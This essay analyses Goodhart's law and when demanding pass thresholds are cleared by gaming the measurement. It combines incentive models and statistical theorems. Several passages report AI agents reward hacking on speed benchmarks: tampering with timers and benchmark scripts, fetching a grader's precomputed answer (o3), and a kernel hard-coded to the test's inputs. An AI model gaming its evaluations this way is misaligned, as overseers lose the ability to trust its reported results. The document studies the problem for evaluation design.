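# Gaming the Measurement to Pass a Demanding Threshold

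## What it means to clear a threshold by gaming its measurement

Many decisions rest on a test with a pass mark. A regulator lets a car onto the market if its measured emissions are below a limit on the test bench. A drug company keeps developing a compound if it reacts strongly enough in an assay, a laboratory test of chemical or biological activity. A software team adopts a new version of a program if it runs faster on a benchmark. In each case, the decision-maker wants a real-world result but checks a measurement that usually goes along with it, so a candidate can pass by producing the result or by corrupting the measurement.

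The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon them" when people use them for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell made much the same point about social indicators, arguing that the more heavily decisions rely on an indicator, the more people try to corrupt it. Neither formulation settles what happens when the pass mark is very high. People often raise a pass mark to be surer of what passes, but whether this works depends on how candidates reach the mark.

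### The timer example

Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files on its own, to make a program ten times faster. A timing test runs the old and new versions and divides the old running time by the new. The agent can get the same measured speedup by finding a better algorithm or by interfering with the test, so that the clock stops early or the old version runs slower than it should.

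The *threshold* is the score a candidate must reach to pass, here 10, and it is demanding if few honest attempts reach it. The *true outcome* is how many times faster the program runs for its users. The *score* is the speedup the timer reports, and the *gap* is the score minus the true outcome. If users used to wait 60 seconds and now wait 20, the true outcome is 3, and if the timer reports 12, the gap is 9. This candidate is a *false pass* because its score reaches the threshold but its true outcome does not. A program with a score of 14 and a true outcome of 11 also has a gap, but it deserves to pass because its true outcome is above the threshold.

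*Gaming* means raising the score without raising the true outcome by the same amount. When an AI system games the signal that trains or grades it, researchers usually call this reward hacking. Speed tests are good places to find it. Shetty and Jain (2025) help run a benchmark in which a model must speed up real software, and it passes only if it keeps the software correct and reaches 95% of a human expert's speedup. They found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests missed.

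The gap can be large enough to reverse a result. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark that asks language models to write fast kernels, the low-level programs that carry out computations on graphics processors, and compares their speed with that of PyTorch, a standard software library. Under the usual protocol, the best model's kernels ran on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. After the researchers repaired the test, the figure was 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch.

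### The formal setting

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models a system with a set S of possible states. A regulator, meaning whoever sets the test, cares about a goal G(s), which assigns a number to every state s, but knows too little to act on G directly. The regulator therefore uses a metric M(s), chooses a threshold c, and accepts a state exactly when M(s) ≥ c.

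In the timer example, the threshold c is 10, M(s) is the timer's figure and G(s) is the real speedup. The state s includes the machine and the timer as well as the program, so a sabotaged timer is one more state with a high M(s). The error is e(s) = M(s) − G(s). A false pass is a state with M(s) ≥ c and G(s) < c, so its error must be at least as large as the shortfall, c − G(s). A program that is really three times faster needs an error of 7 to clear a threshold of 10, and an error of 97 to clear a threshold of 100. A higher threshold therefore requires more of both cheats and honest candidates, and much of the dispute is about which of them can meet the extra requirement more easily.

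In a post from the days of GPT-3, OpenAI measured how strongly a threshold selects by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that a random candidate passes. If about one random candidate in 22,000 passes, the selection amounts to 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm), roughly the same as drawing 60,000 candidates and keeping the best. In OpenAI's settings at the time, such as text summarization, training against a stand-in for human judgment could typically reach around 10 nats before performance on the true objective began to fall. That figure is specific to those systems, but the unit is useful for comparing a lax threshold with a severe one.

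### Four ways for a metric to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four effects by which selection or pressure breaks the link between M and G.

Noise alone can produce the *regressional* effect. If M equals G plus a random error, choosing high values of M also favors errors that raise the score, so programs that score just above 10 will on average be somewhat slower than they look. This affects every inexact metric, though in the simple case a higher score still indicates a better program.

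The *causal* effect occurs when the regulator's own intervention changes the metric without affecting the goal. For example, a manager who runs the new version of a program on a faster machine than the old version raises the score without improving the program.

In the *adversarial* effect, someone with different aims from the regulator acts on the metric, knowing that the regulator will rely on it. The standard illustration is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. An agent that wants the score but doesn't care about the speed is in the same position as the breeders.

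The *extremal* effect matters most here. It occurs when selection pushes M into a range where its ordinary relationship with G no longer holds, and it comes in two forms. In the form Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the metric is an approximation that works well enough over the familiar range but omits terms that grow outside it. For example, a timer might always record 0.05 seconds too little. If the old program needs 1 second, the timer shows 0.95. A rewrite that needs 0.5 seconds shows 0.45, so it scores 2.1 against a true speedup of 2, and nobody would notice. But the same error produces a false pass at the top of the scale, where a rewrite that needs 0.14 seconds shows 0.09 and scores 10.6 against a true speedup of 7.1.

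The other form is a change of regime, where the relationship differs beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate. A clock that ticks a hundred times a second has a similar boundary. It works for programs that take half a second, but many that take less than a hundredth of a second will register as taking no time.

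A demanding threshold accepts only extreme scores, so every pass comes from the range where these failures occur. The designer also has the least experience with scores in that range. Someone who has checked a timer against fifty ordinary rewrites, none more than three times faster than the original, has good evidence about how the timer handles a twofold speedup and almost none about how it handles a tenfold one.

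The true outcome may also have a limit that the score lacks. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) calculate a minimum running time for each task. This is the longer of the time the processor needs to do the arithmetic at its peak rate and the time it needs to move the data at its full memory bandwidth. If a program appears to finish sooner, they treat the reading as a signal for an audit, because either the calculation or the measurement is wrong. If a threshold is set beyond the true physical limit, no program can meet it, so every recorded pass is false.

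### Three routes to a false pass

The four effects describe how a metric and a goal diverge. When judging a particular candidate, it is often more useful to ask how its error arose, especially whether anything was aiming to produce it.

An *artifact* is a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the measurement, without anyone intending it. The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues examined had such a flaw because it compared generated kernels against PyTorch with a common hardware acceleration switched off, although users can turn it on with a single setting. A kernel that used the acceleration therefore looked much faster than PyTorch when it only matched what practitioners already had. Turning the setting on made PyTorch more than 1.5 times faster on 24% of the problems. On the benchmark's middle level of difficulty, that correction alone lowered the best model's score from 1.67 to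 0.88. No model had to know about the flaw, because the protocol kept the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts, and such a rule selects whatever the flaw favors.

A candidate can also be *tuned to the test's conditions*, so that it does well there and nowhere else. One task in the same benchmark was to compute ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The test drew all its inputs from between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel's test answers were correct, the timing was accurate, and it scored a speedup of 374, although it would have given wrong answers for negative numbers.

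The boundary of this category is less clear than the example suggests. Zhang and colleagues treat a kernel written only for inputs of one shape as legitimate engineering, but treat one written only for inputs of one sign as a failure. That distinction seems sensible, but it depends on a judgment about what users need. A designer who has never said which conditions the true outcome covers will have trouble arguing that a candidate that works only in narrow conditions is a cheat.

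Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, defines *tampering* as modifying code or state that the evaluation relies on, so as to change what it measures instead of improving the solution. In one example, similar to the timer example, an agent has to make a matrix multiplication program four times faster. It edits the benchmark script, makes a superficial change to the program, and obtains a reported speedup of 5.1, of which 4.7 comes from the edits to the script. The example is a synthetic reconstruction of patterns that recurred across runs, so its numbers illustrate how tampering works but are not data.

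When Lin and colleagues set AI agents to optimize the programs in their benchmark, they flagged 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking. Some of these hid work from the timer or interfered with the timing functions. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes a case in which METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel. The model's code fetched the answer the grader had already computed and kept the grader from timing the work properly, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes after similar behavior. Showing that tampering was deliberate therefore takes evidence about the particular case beyond a wrong score.

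Only tuning and tampering count as gaming, and only when a candidate does them in order to pass. A measurement artifact produces the same false pass without anyone gaming the test, so catching cheats does not by itself make a test valid.

### Heavy and light tails

The frequency of false passes also depends on how often the measurement is badly wrong. Statisticians describe this by the tail of a distribution, the part that holds its largest values. Human height has a light tail. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives the heights of the tallest and shortest men on record as 272 and 57 centimeters, a ratio of 4.8. Town populations have a heavy tail, and in the same comparison the largest American city had at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. Meeting a few hundred people gives a fair idea of how tall people get, but visiting a few hundred small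 towns may not give any idea that a city as large as New York is possible.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, is a standard example of a light-tailed distribution. A simulation in QuantEcon's lecture *Heavy-Tailed Distributions* drew a million values from it, and none lay five or more standard deviations from the mean. The exponential distribution is the formal dividing line between light and heavy tails. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the probability that X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−μx) for every positive μ. For example, raising x from 10 to 20 makes this probability about 22,000 times smaller if it equals e^(−x), but only halves it if it equals 1/x.

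A timer can have errors of both kinds. Other programs on the machine may delay a run by a few percent, but these delays rarely add up to a large error. Because a speedup is a ratio, however, anything that brings the recorded time close to zero raises the score to the hundreds or thousands, as with the ReLU kernel's speedup of 374.

People disagree about how a demanding threshold affects the share of false passes. Some argue that gaming predominates at high thresholds, because honest improvement gets harder as the threshold rises while corrupting the measurement takes about the same effort. Others argue that high scores stay trustworthy as long as large measurement errors are rare enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) supports this view with a proof that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal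 and measure. A third view is that the result depends on the test's design, and that whoever builds the test can make gaming a worse option than honest improvement by controlling what a candidate can see and alter, and what it stands to lose if someone checks.

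## The case that gaming becomes the cheaper route as the bar rises

The first position holds that real improvement gets harder as the threshold rises, because people make the easy improvements first. Interfering with a test, however, often takes a single discovery, after which a very high score takes little more effort than a modest one. At some threshold, then, gaming becomes easier than improving.

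Economists and AI researchers make different parts of this case. Economists mostly study people who decide where to put their effort, such as teachers or building contractors. AI researchers more often study searches through many candidates, which can turn up false passes even if no candidate intends to cheat.

### How measurement moves effort

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. The teacher can spend time on the basic skills the tests cover or on untested qualities such as curiosity and creative thinking.

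In the simplest version of the model, the teacher's personal burden depends only on total effort, and the wage is αx + β, where x is the measured result, α is the bonus for each unit of it, and β is a fixed salary. Only time spent on tested skills earns a bonus, so a teacher who responds to pay will move all their hours from creative thinking to tested skills. This happens with any positive α, and the teacher is willing to divide the time as the school asks only if there is no bonus.

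Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely reward finishing on time. A homeowner can easily check the completion date, but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those unmeasured qualities, the best contract of this form pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. This result depends on people willingly doing a certain amount of work without a bonus. Many contractors may do so, but a candidate that cares only about passing would not.

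The framework covers faking what a test measures as well as the milder problem of neglecting what it leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. They also note that an agent who can manipulate the measure, for example by adjusting accounting figures, creates much the same problem for an employer as random measurement error. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) examines pay based on something other than the employer's real objective, including cases where workers game the measure. Such contracts generally fail to produce the best effort, and the size of the shortfall depends on the statistical relationship between the measure and the objective.

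Both works consider the strength of the reward rather than the height of a pass mark, and their usual advice is to weaken the reward when the measure is poor. They give good reasons to expect effort to move toward whatever raises the score, but a claim about rising bars also has to explain how much harder each route becomes as the bar rises.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, come closer to such an account. They apply the economists' model to AI agents and assume that an evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter. An agent whose behavior responds to the evaluation then puts too little effort into the qualities it leaves out. They expect the problem to get worse as agents gain tools, because designers have to test how the tools work together as well as individually. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so if testing grows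 only in proportion to the number of tools, it covers a shrinking share of the combinations.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that an agent switches from productive work to gaming as its resources grow. With few resources, it gains most from productive work, but the return on further work diminishes until it gains more by making its output harder to evaluate. They don't claim to have proved this, since they haven't shown in general that the net benefit of degrading the evaluation rises steadily. Their switch also depends on the agent's capability rather than the height of the bar. But in both this model and the next, the switch happens because returns to honest work diminish faster than returns to gaming.

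### A cost model with a switch point

Suppose a candidate can reach a threshold T by combining real performance, a, with gaming, m, so that a + m = T. The true outcome is a, and m is the gap between it and the score. Real performance takes a² units of effort, so each further unit of performance takes more effort than the one before. Gaming takes a fixed 25 units of effort to find a flaw and work out how to exploit it, plus 1 for each unit it adds to the score.

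An honest candidate sets m to zero, at a cost of T². A candidate who games still does a little real work, stopping at a = 0.5, because the next unit of real performance costs about 2a and the next unit of gaming costs 1. The total cost is then 0.25 for the real work, 25 for the exploit and T − 0.5 for the gaming, or T + 24.75. The two routes cost the same when T² = T + 24.75, which gives T = 5.5.

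| Threshold | Cost of honest pass | Cost of gamed pass | Real performance on the cheaper route | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 27.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 29.75 | 5 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 30.25 | 30.25 | 5.5 or 0.5 | 0 or 5 |
| 6 | 36 | 30.75 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 34.75 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 400 | 44.75 | 0.5 | 19.5 |

Real performance drops abruptly at the switch point. A designer who raises the bar from 5 to 6 hopes for a 20% improvement but gets performance that is 90% worse. The designer can't predict the drop from earlier results, because every pass up to that point was honest and every increase in the bar produced an equal increase in real performance. Nor can the designer detect it from the scores afterward, because candidates keep meeting the bar exactly.

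For a fixed cost F, the switch to gaming comes at T = 0.5 + √F. Raising the fixed cost from 25 to 100 moves the switch only from 5.5 to 10.5. A designer who wants to set the bar about twice as high without inviting gaming has to roughly quadruple the fixed cost of gaming. An expected penalty for cheating would add to F.

The value of a pass also matters, because candidates can give up. If a pass is worth less than 30.25, nobody games, however high the bar is. Candidates work honestly while the bar is low enough, then drop out. If a pass is worth 40, honest work is worthwhile only up to a bar of about 6.3, while gaming is worthwhile up to 15.25. Between those heights, a candidate who refuses to cheat has no reason to enter, and every pass is a false one. A demanding test with a valuable prize can therefore drive out the candidates it was meant to find.

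### What the switch depends on

These numbers are only an illustration, and different cost curves give quite different results.

If gaming has no fixed cost, candidates do real work up to 0.5 and game any remainder, so there is no sudden switch to gaming. Above 0.5, the gap grows by one for each unit added to the threshold. The fixed cost therefore explains why gaming begins suddenly at a high bar, but not why the gap keeps growing afterward. It keeps growing because each additional unit of gaming costs no more than the first.

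Now suppose that both costs are quadratic and gaming costs four times as much as real work, so that the total is a² + 4m². The cheapest way to pass is then always four parts real performance to one part gaming. When the bar rises from 10 to 100, the gap grows from 2 to 20, but it stays at a fifth of the score, and real performance rises from 8 to 80. The growing gap therefore doesn't support the position. A designer in this situation should keep raising the bar and discount the scores.

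If gaming gets harder faster than real work does, high scores become more trustworthy. Suppose the total effort is a² + m³, where a is the part of the score earned by real work and m is the gap added by gaming. The easiest way to pass a bar of 2.5 then includes a gap of 1, or 40% of the score. At a bar of 28, the gap is 4, or 14%. The position therefore holds only if each further unit of gaming still takes little effort at bars where each further unit of honest work takes a lot.

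Some tests meet that condition. Once a program has stopped the clock early, a reported speedup of 1,000 takes no more work than one of 10. The ReLU kernel that scored 374 would have cleared any lower bar with the same few lines of code. An exam with a hundred questions doesn't meet the condition if a student has to obtain each answer separately. Each stolen answer is worth only one mark, and the fiftieth may well be harder to get than the first.

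### When candidates take the test again and again

The cost model describes a single test, while *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) studies candidates who face a test repeatedly. In its model, each unit of real improvement has a fixed cost, and each unit of gaming has a lower fixed cost. Nobody improves in a single test, because gaming gets the same result at a lower cost.

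Repeated testing favors real improvement because some of it lasts until the next test, whereas a candidate has to game each test anew. Let β be the weight a candidate gives to the next period relative to this one, and γ the share of a skill that survives until then. The effective long-run cost of improvement is its unit cost multiplied by 1 − βγ. If improvement costs 2 a unit, gaming costs 1, and both β and γ are 0.9, the effective cost of improvement is 0.38, so improving can be the better choice even though its unit cost is twice as high.

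Even so, Huang and colleagues prove that gaming replaces honest improvement as the bar rises. At lower bars, candidates improve if they are close enough and otherwise do nothing. At middling bars, those nearest the threshold improve, those further away game the measurement, and those furthest away do nothing. Above a certain height, nobody improves, because the effort of keeping a skill at that level outweighs the reward. Candidates within reach of the threshold game the measurement, and the rest do nothing.

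Candidates in this model switch to gaming because skill takes effort to maintain, so the result supports the position without the simpler model's assumptions that gaming takes a fixed effort and improvement takes increasing effort. However, Huang and colleagues also find an exception at very low bars. Passing can itself make a candidate more capable, for example when good marks win a student more of the teacher's attention. If the bar is so low that this boost outweighs the natural loss of skill, candidates may game at least part of the way to a pass and rely on the boost for the rest. Lowering the bar therefore doesn't always make candidates more honest. The same work also shows that a well-chosen series of rising bars can lead candidates to honest success at high levels.

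### Searching through many candidates

The argument from AI safety applies even if no one weighs gaming against real improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, coined the term *Goodhart's Curse* for what happens when a powerful optimizer maximizes a stand-in measure U instead of the true value V. Even if U is right on average, the search tends to find places where U is too high. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, explains this using a known problem with auctions. If many people bid their honest estimates for an item worth $10, the winner is probably someone who overestimated its value.

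The same thing happens when one person compares many options, and the options with the least reliable estimates cause most of the harm. In Arbital's example, five options are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others lose $20 each, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors are normally distributed, the option with the highest estimate is one of the bad ones about nine times in ten.

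Suppose an option passes if its estimate is at least $8. Then 84% of the good options and 39% of the bad ones pass, so about two-thirds of all passes are good. If the designer raises the pass mark to $15, fewer than 1% of the good options pass but 36% of the bad ones still do, and fewer than 2% of passes are good.

Arbital also describes an AI trained to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, enough to pass a modest threshold. But it would produce perhaps 10⁻³⁰ times as many as the AI could get by filling space with microscopic smiley faces, so only the smiley faces could pass a threshold near the maximum.

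Yudkowsky's article acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly written out the precise conditions under which his version of the argument holds, and it includes a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant. If the score and the true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest score is still the best strategy and will probably yield a very high true value. The opposing position starts from cases like this one.

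### How a rare exploit comes to dominate

A calculation with base rates makes the search argument more exact. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the test and always passes. The rest are honest, and their chance of passing depends on the bar. The table shows the expected results for 10 million candidates.

| Honest candidates who pass | Honest passes | Gamed passes | Gamed share of all passes |
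|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 100 | 99% |

The number of exploits is the same in every row. Most designers could tolerate them at the lowest bar, but at the highest, a designer who picks a passing candidate at random will almost certainly pick a false one. This result requires neither a preference for extreme scores nor an intention to cheat, so it applies to artifacts as well as gaming.

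The table also shows that raising the bar eventually stops working as a filter. Between the second and third rows, the test becomes a hundred times harder for honest candidates, but total passes fall only from 200 to 101. OpenAI measured the strength of selection in nats, and a bar that one honest candidate in 10 million can reach should select by about 16 nats. With these exploits in the pool, no bar can select by more than 11.5 nats. A designer might be able to spot this, since a pass rate that hardly falls when the test gets much harder is a sign that something other than merit is getting candidates through.

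Choosing the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random passing one can make selecting an exploit more likely. If the exploit outscores all honest work, it wins whenever it appears in the pool. The chance that it appears at least once is about 1% with 1,000 candidates and 63% with 100,000. This is one way to understand Arbital's claim that a more powerful AI, which in effect searches a larger space, would find smaller loopholes.

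Checking the test beforehand may miss the problem, since a designer who examines 1,000 ordinary candidates has a 99% chance of seeing no exploit. Garrabrant's work on such extremal effects grew out of Yudkowsky's idea, which Garrabrant took up in the post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*.

An adversary can cause such a failure on purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant model a regulator whose score is its goal plus an error X, and an agent that favors states according to its own goal multiplied by X. When the errors center on zero, the agent's goal is uncorrelated with this selection rule across the whole population. But a correlation appears once the regulator keeps only the states with high scores, which tend to have large positive errors. The regulator's selection then serves the agent's goal, even though the problem was not visible in the data from before the selection.

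### Three assumptions behind the case

Both arguments depend on the test having a flaw. Wang and Huang consider this almost undeniable because any evaluation of limited size leaves something out, though they make an exception for formal verification. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the flaw is inevitable for general-purpose AI, because developers want such systems to satisfy human preferences, which nobody can fully express as a mathematical function. The paper adds that nobody can predict when further optimization will start to do harm, and concludes that developers should limit optimization.

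That reasoning is stronger for AI systems with very broad aims than for tests with narrow ones. It may be impossible to say exactly what people want from a general assistant, but a tenfold speedup in a program isn't hard to define, and a company can check it by timing the program on its customers' machines. A test can also be incomplete without being exploitable. A speed test that ignores readability allows candidates to write unreadable code, which matters if readability is part of the true outcome, but it doesn't necessarily allow a slow program to pass as a fast one.

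The second assumption is that candidates can reach the flaw. In the cost model, a fixed cost of one million for finding an exploit moves the switch from 5.5 to about 1,000. In the search argument, the frequency of exploits matters instead. If only one candidate in 10 million finds the flaw, gamed passes don't make up half of the total until honest passes are just as rare. Making a flaw harder to reach therefore delays the problem without removing it, though a long enough delay may be all a designer needs.

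Greater capability lowers the switch point only if it helps with gaming more than it helps with the task. People sometimes assume that more capable candidates will game more because they can reach more flaws, but those candidates are also better at honest work. If real performance takes a candidate a quarter as much effort as before and the effort of gaming doesn't change, the switch point rises from 5.5 to 12. If all the effort involved in gaming also falls to a quarter, the switch point stays at 5.5. Neither argument establishes that capability helps more with gaming than with the task.

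The third assumption, that one exploit serves any bar, is the one I would expect to fail most often outside computing.

 

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) analyzes a game in which it does fail. A firm announces a threshold, and applicants can manipulate their score, improve their qualifications or do nothing. Manipulation is easier, but improvement is more likely to raise the score a lot, just as studying can add more to an exam result than cheating can.

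Under these conditions, a higher threshold can encourage honest improvement. Applicants just below the threshold still prefer manipulation, because they need only a small boost that takes little effort. Those further away choose to improve, because manipulation is unlikely to raise their scores enough. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates these choices sets a stricter threshold than one that doesn't. Unqualified applicants then manipulate less and improve more, although some qualified applicants who would have passed the lower threshold now manipulate to pass the higher one. But if improvement takes too much effort, applicants either manipulate or do nothing, wherever the firm sets the threshold.

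Suppose a similar limit applies in the cost model, so that the exploit can add at most 5 to the score. The switch still comes at 5.5, and above it a pass that includes gaming is always cheaper than a fully honest one. But the gap between score and real performance can't exceed 5, so candidates have to supply the rest through real work. Real performance falls to 0.5 at the switch, then rises to 5 at a bar of 10 and 15 at a bar of 20. Above the switch, a higher bar therefore still gets the designer better work, even though every candidate has gamed the test.

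## The case that high scores stay trustworthy when errors are rarely large

If an exploit can add only five points, candidates still have to do real work to pass a high enough bar. The second position generalizes this reasoning from effort to frequencies. It holds that a higher bar yields more of the true outcome unless large errors are more common than large successes.

### Normal outcomes and normal errors

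Let V be a candidate's true outcome and X its error, so that the score is V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Candidates who score 6 then have an average true outcome of 3. Neyman (2023) does the same calculation in *How much do you believe your results?* for cases such as trials of social programs, where a measured performance of 4 implies an expected quality of 2 and noise accounts for the rest.

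The even split arises because the normal distribution's density falls quickly at extreme values. The probability density of a pair of values is proportional to e^(−(V² + X²)/2). A candidate can score 6 with V = 3 and X = 3, where the squares sum to 18, or with V = 0 and X = 6, where they sum to 36. The first combination is e⁹, or about 8,100, times as likely as the second.

Almost every pass at a bar of 6 is strictly a false pass, because the true outcome is usually nearer 3. But the score overstates true outcomes by the same proportion at every high score, so a designer who knows this can correct for it. Selecting by score is also inefficient. About one candidate in 90,000 scores 6 or more, and their true outcomes average 71% of the average for the top one in 90,000 by true outcome. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) describes such a measure as inefficient but not doomed.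 With a noisier test, higher scores still imply better true outcomes, but the gain is smaller. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, a score of 6 implies a true outcome of only 0.6, and a score of 12 implies 1.2.

### Two theorems about very high bars

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is mainly about language models trained against a learned stand-in for human judgment, but two of its theorems concern a plain threshold. They describe the average V among candidates scoring at least t, as t grows. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

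Under Theorem 6, the average V among passing candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that V has no upper limit and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows. Normally distributed errors meet the second condition.

For any level c, a candidate with V below c needs an error greater than t − c to pass, while a candidate with V above c + 1 can pass with an error one unit smaller. That unit matters more as the bar rises. A standard normal error is about 290 times as likely to exceed 5 as to exceed 6, and about 40,000 times as likely to exceed 10 as to exceed 11. As the bar rises, candidates below c therefore shrink toward zero as a share of those who pass. Since this holds for every c, the average V of those who pass rises without limit.

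Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors and adds two conditions. First, the errors must be *subexponential*, meaning that as x grows, the chance of two independent errors adding up to more than x approaches twice the chance of a single error exceeding x. When two such errors have a huge sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. Second, the tail of V must be sufficiently lighter than that of X that, for some p > 1, the ratio t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows. The average V among passing candidates then returns to its average among all candidates, as if the designer had chosen at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

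It happens because a better true outcome hardly improves a candidate's chances. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. At a bar of 100, a candidate with V = 0 needs an error above 100 and a candidate with V = 3 needs one above 97, which is only about 10% more likely. At a bar of 1,000, the better candidate is only 0.9% more likely to pass. A candidate could also pass on merit alone, but the condition on V's tail makes that far rarer than a huge error. Few candidates pass by combining a fairly large V with a fairly large X, because one huge error is more likely than both together.

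If V has the much heavier tail instead, nearly all of a very high score is real. If the two tails are equally heavy, Thomas and Kwa explain, a high score is equally likely to be almost all value or almost all error. Heavy-tailed errors therefore make high scores useless as evidence of value only when very large values are even rarer than very large errors.

Statisticians knew of this effect long before anyone applied it to AI. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling*, trace it to de Finetti in 1961 and to Lindley, who suggested in 1968 that heavy-tailed models would protect an estimate from outliers. In 1973, Dawid worked out when an estimate should ignore an extreme observation. This helps someone who is estimating a quantity from many readings and can ignore a wild one, but a demanding threshold selects the wild readings and discards the rest.

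### Limited outcomes and intermediate errors

Many true outcomes have an upper limit, as a program's speed does. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a counterpart of the two theorems for this case, using a rule that picks the highest-scoring of N candidates. As N grows, the winner's expected true outcome approaches that limit if the errors are normally distributed, but returns to the average without selection if they are heavy-tailed.

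Exponential errors are the boundary case, where the average V of the selected candidates levels off as the bar rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the exponential error averages 0.2. Selection raises the average V from 0.5 to 0.81 by the time the bar reaches 1, and the average stays there however much higher the bar goes. An extra unit of error is equally hard to get however large the error already is, so better candidates keep their advantage but don't extend it.

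Gui and colleagues also find the exact condition under which a higher score never implies a worse candidate, whatever the distribution of true outcomes. The error's probability density must be log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never bends upward. Normal and exponential errors meet this condition. For any error that doesn't, there is some distribution of true outcomes for which a higher score implies a worse candidate. Unlike the theorems about very high bars, this result applies to bars of any height.

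### One large error in a thousand

A simple mixture shows why the difference matters. Suppose the true outcome V is standard normal, and the test measures 999 candidates in 1,000 perfectly but adds 10 to the score of the remaining one, whatever its true outcome.

| Bar | Candidates who pass | Share of passes with the error | Average V among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1 in 42 | 4% | 2.27 |
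| 3 | 1 in 430 | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1 in 970 | 97% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.97% | 0.001 |
| 12 | 1 in 44,000 | 100% | 2.37 |

The errors account for most of the top scores, just as the exploits did in the earlier base-rate calculation. Because they occur regardless of merit, the average true outcome among top scorers falls almost to zero. Once the bar rises above 10, it starts to select for merit again, because even a candidate with the error needs a positive V to pass.

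The errors here never exceed 10, so they have no heavy tail. Adding a tiny normal error to every score would satisfy the condition of Theorem 6 exactly and leave the table almost unchanged. By the theorem, the average V of passing candidates eventually grows without limit as the bar rises. But a designer who relied on this and set the bar anywhere from 4 to 8 would get candidates barely better than random ones. The best bar in the lower range is about 2.45, which one candidate in 120 passes, and those who pass have an average V of 2.44. No higher bar does as well until just above 12, which only about one candidate in 50,000 passes.

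Log-concavity gives the right warning, because the error's density has a second peak at 10 and so must bend upward on the way there.

Mathematical limits can also make a test look worse than it is in practice. In a simulation by Kwa and colleagues, V had a standard deviation of 2 and the errors were heavy-tailed, mostly with a standard deviation of 1. In most cases, choosing the highest score from a growing pool improved the true outcome until the pool held roughly 100 to 1,000 candidates, after which the outcome declined. With the most extreme error distribution, selection never helped noticeably. Gui and colleagues simulated one mildly heavy-tailed error for which selection was still helping at 512 candidates, the largest pool they tried.

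A designer therefore needs to know how often large errors occur among the candidates actually tested. Gui and colleagues show that if the test mis-scores a share π of candidates, in any way, the expected true outcome of the best-scoring of N candidates changes by at most Nπ times the range of possible outcomes. If one candidate in 1,000 is mis-scored, the change is at most 1% of the range for a pool of 10, but for a pool of 1,000 the bound equals the full range and so guarantees nothing.

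### Useless selection and harmful selection

Raising the bar may stop helping or start to do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish these two cases by the correlation between score and true outcome among the candidates who pass. They call the result a *weak* Goodhart's law if the correlation falls to about zero, since pushing the score higher is then useless, and a *strong* one if the correlation turns negative, since pushing the score higher is then harmful.

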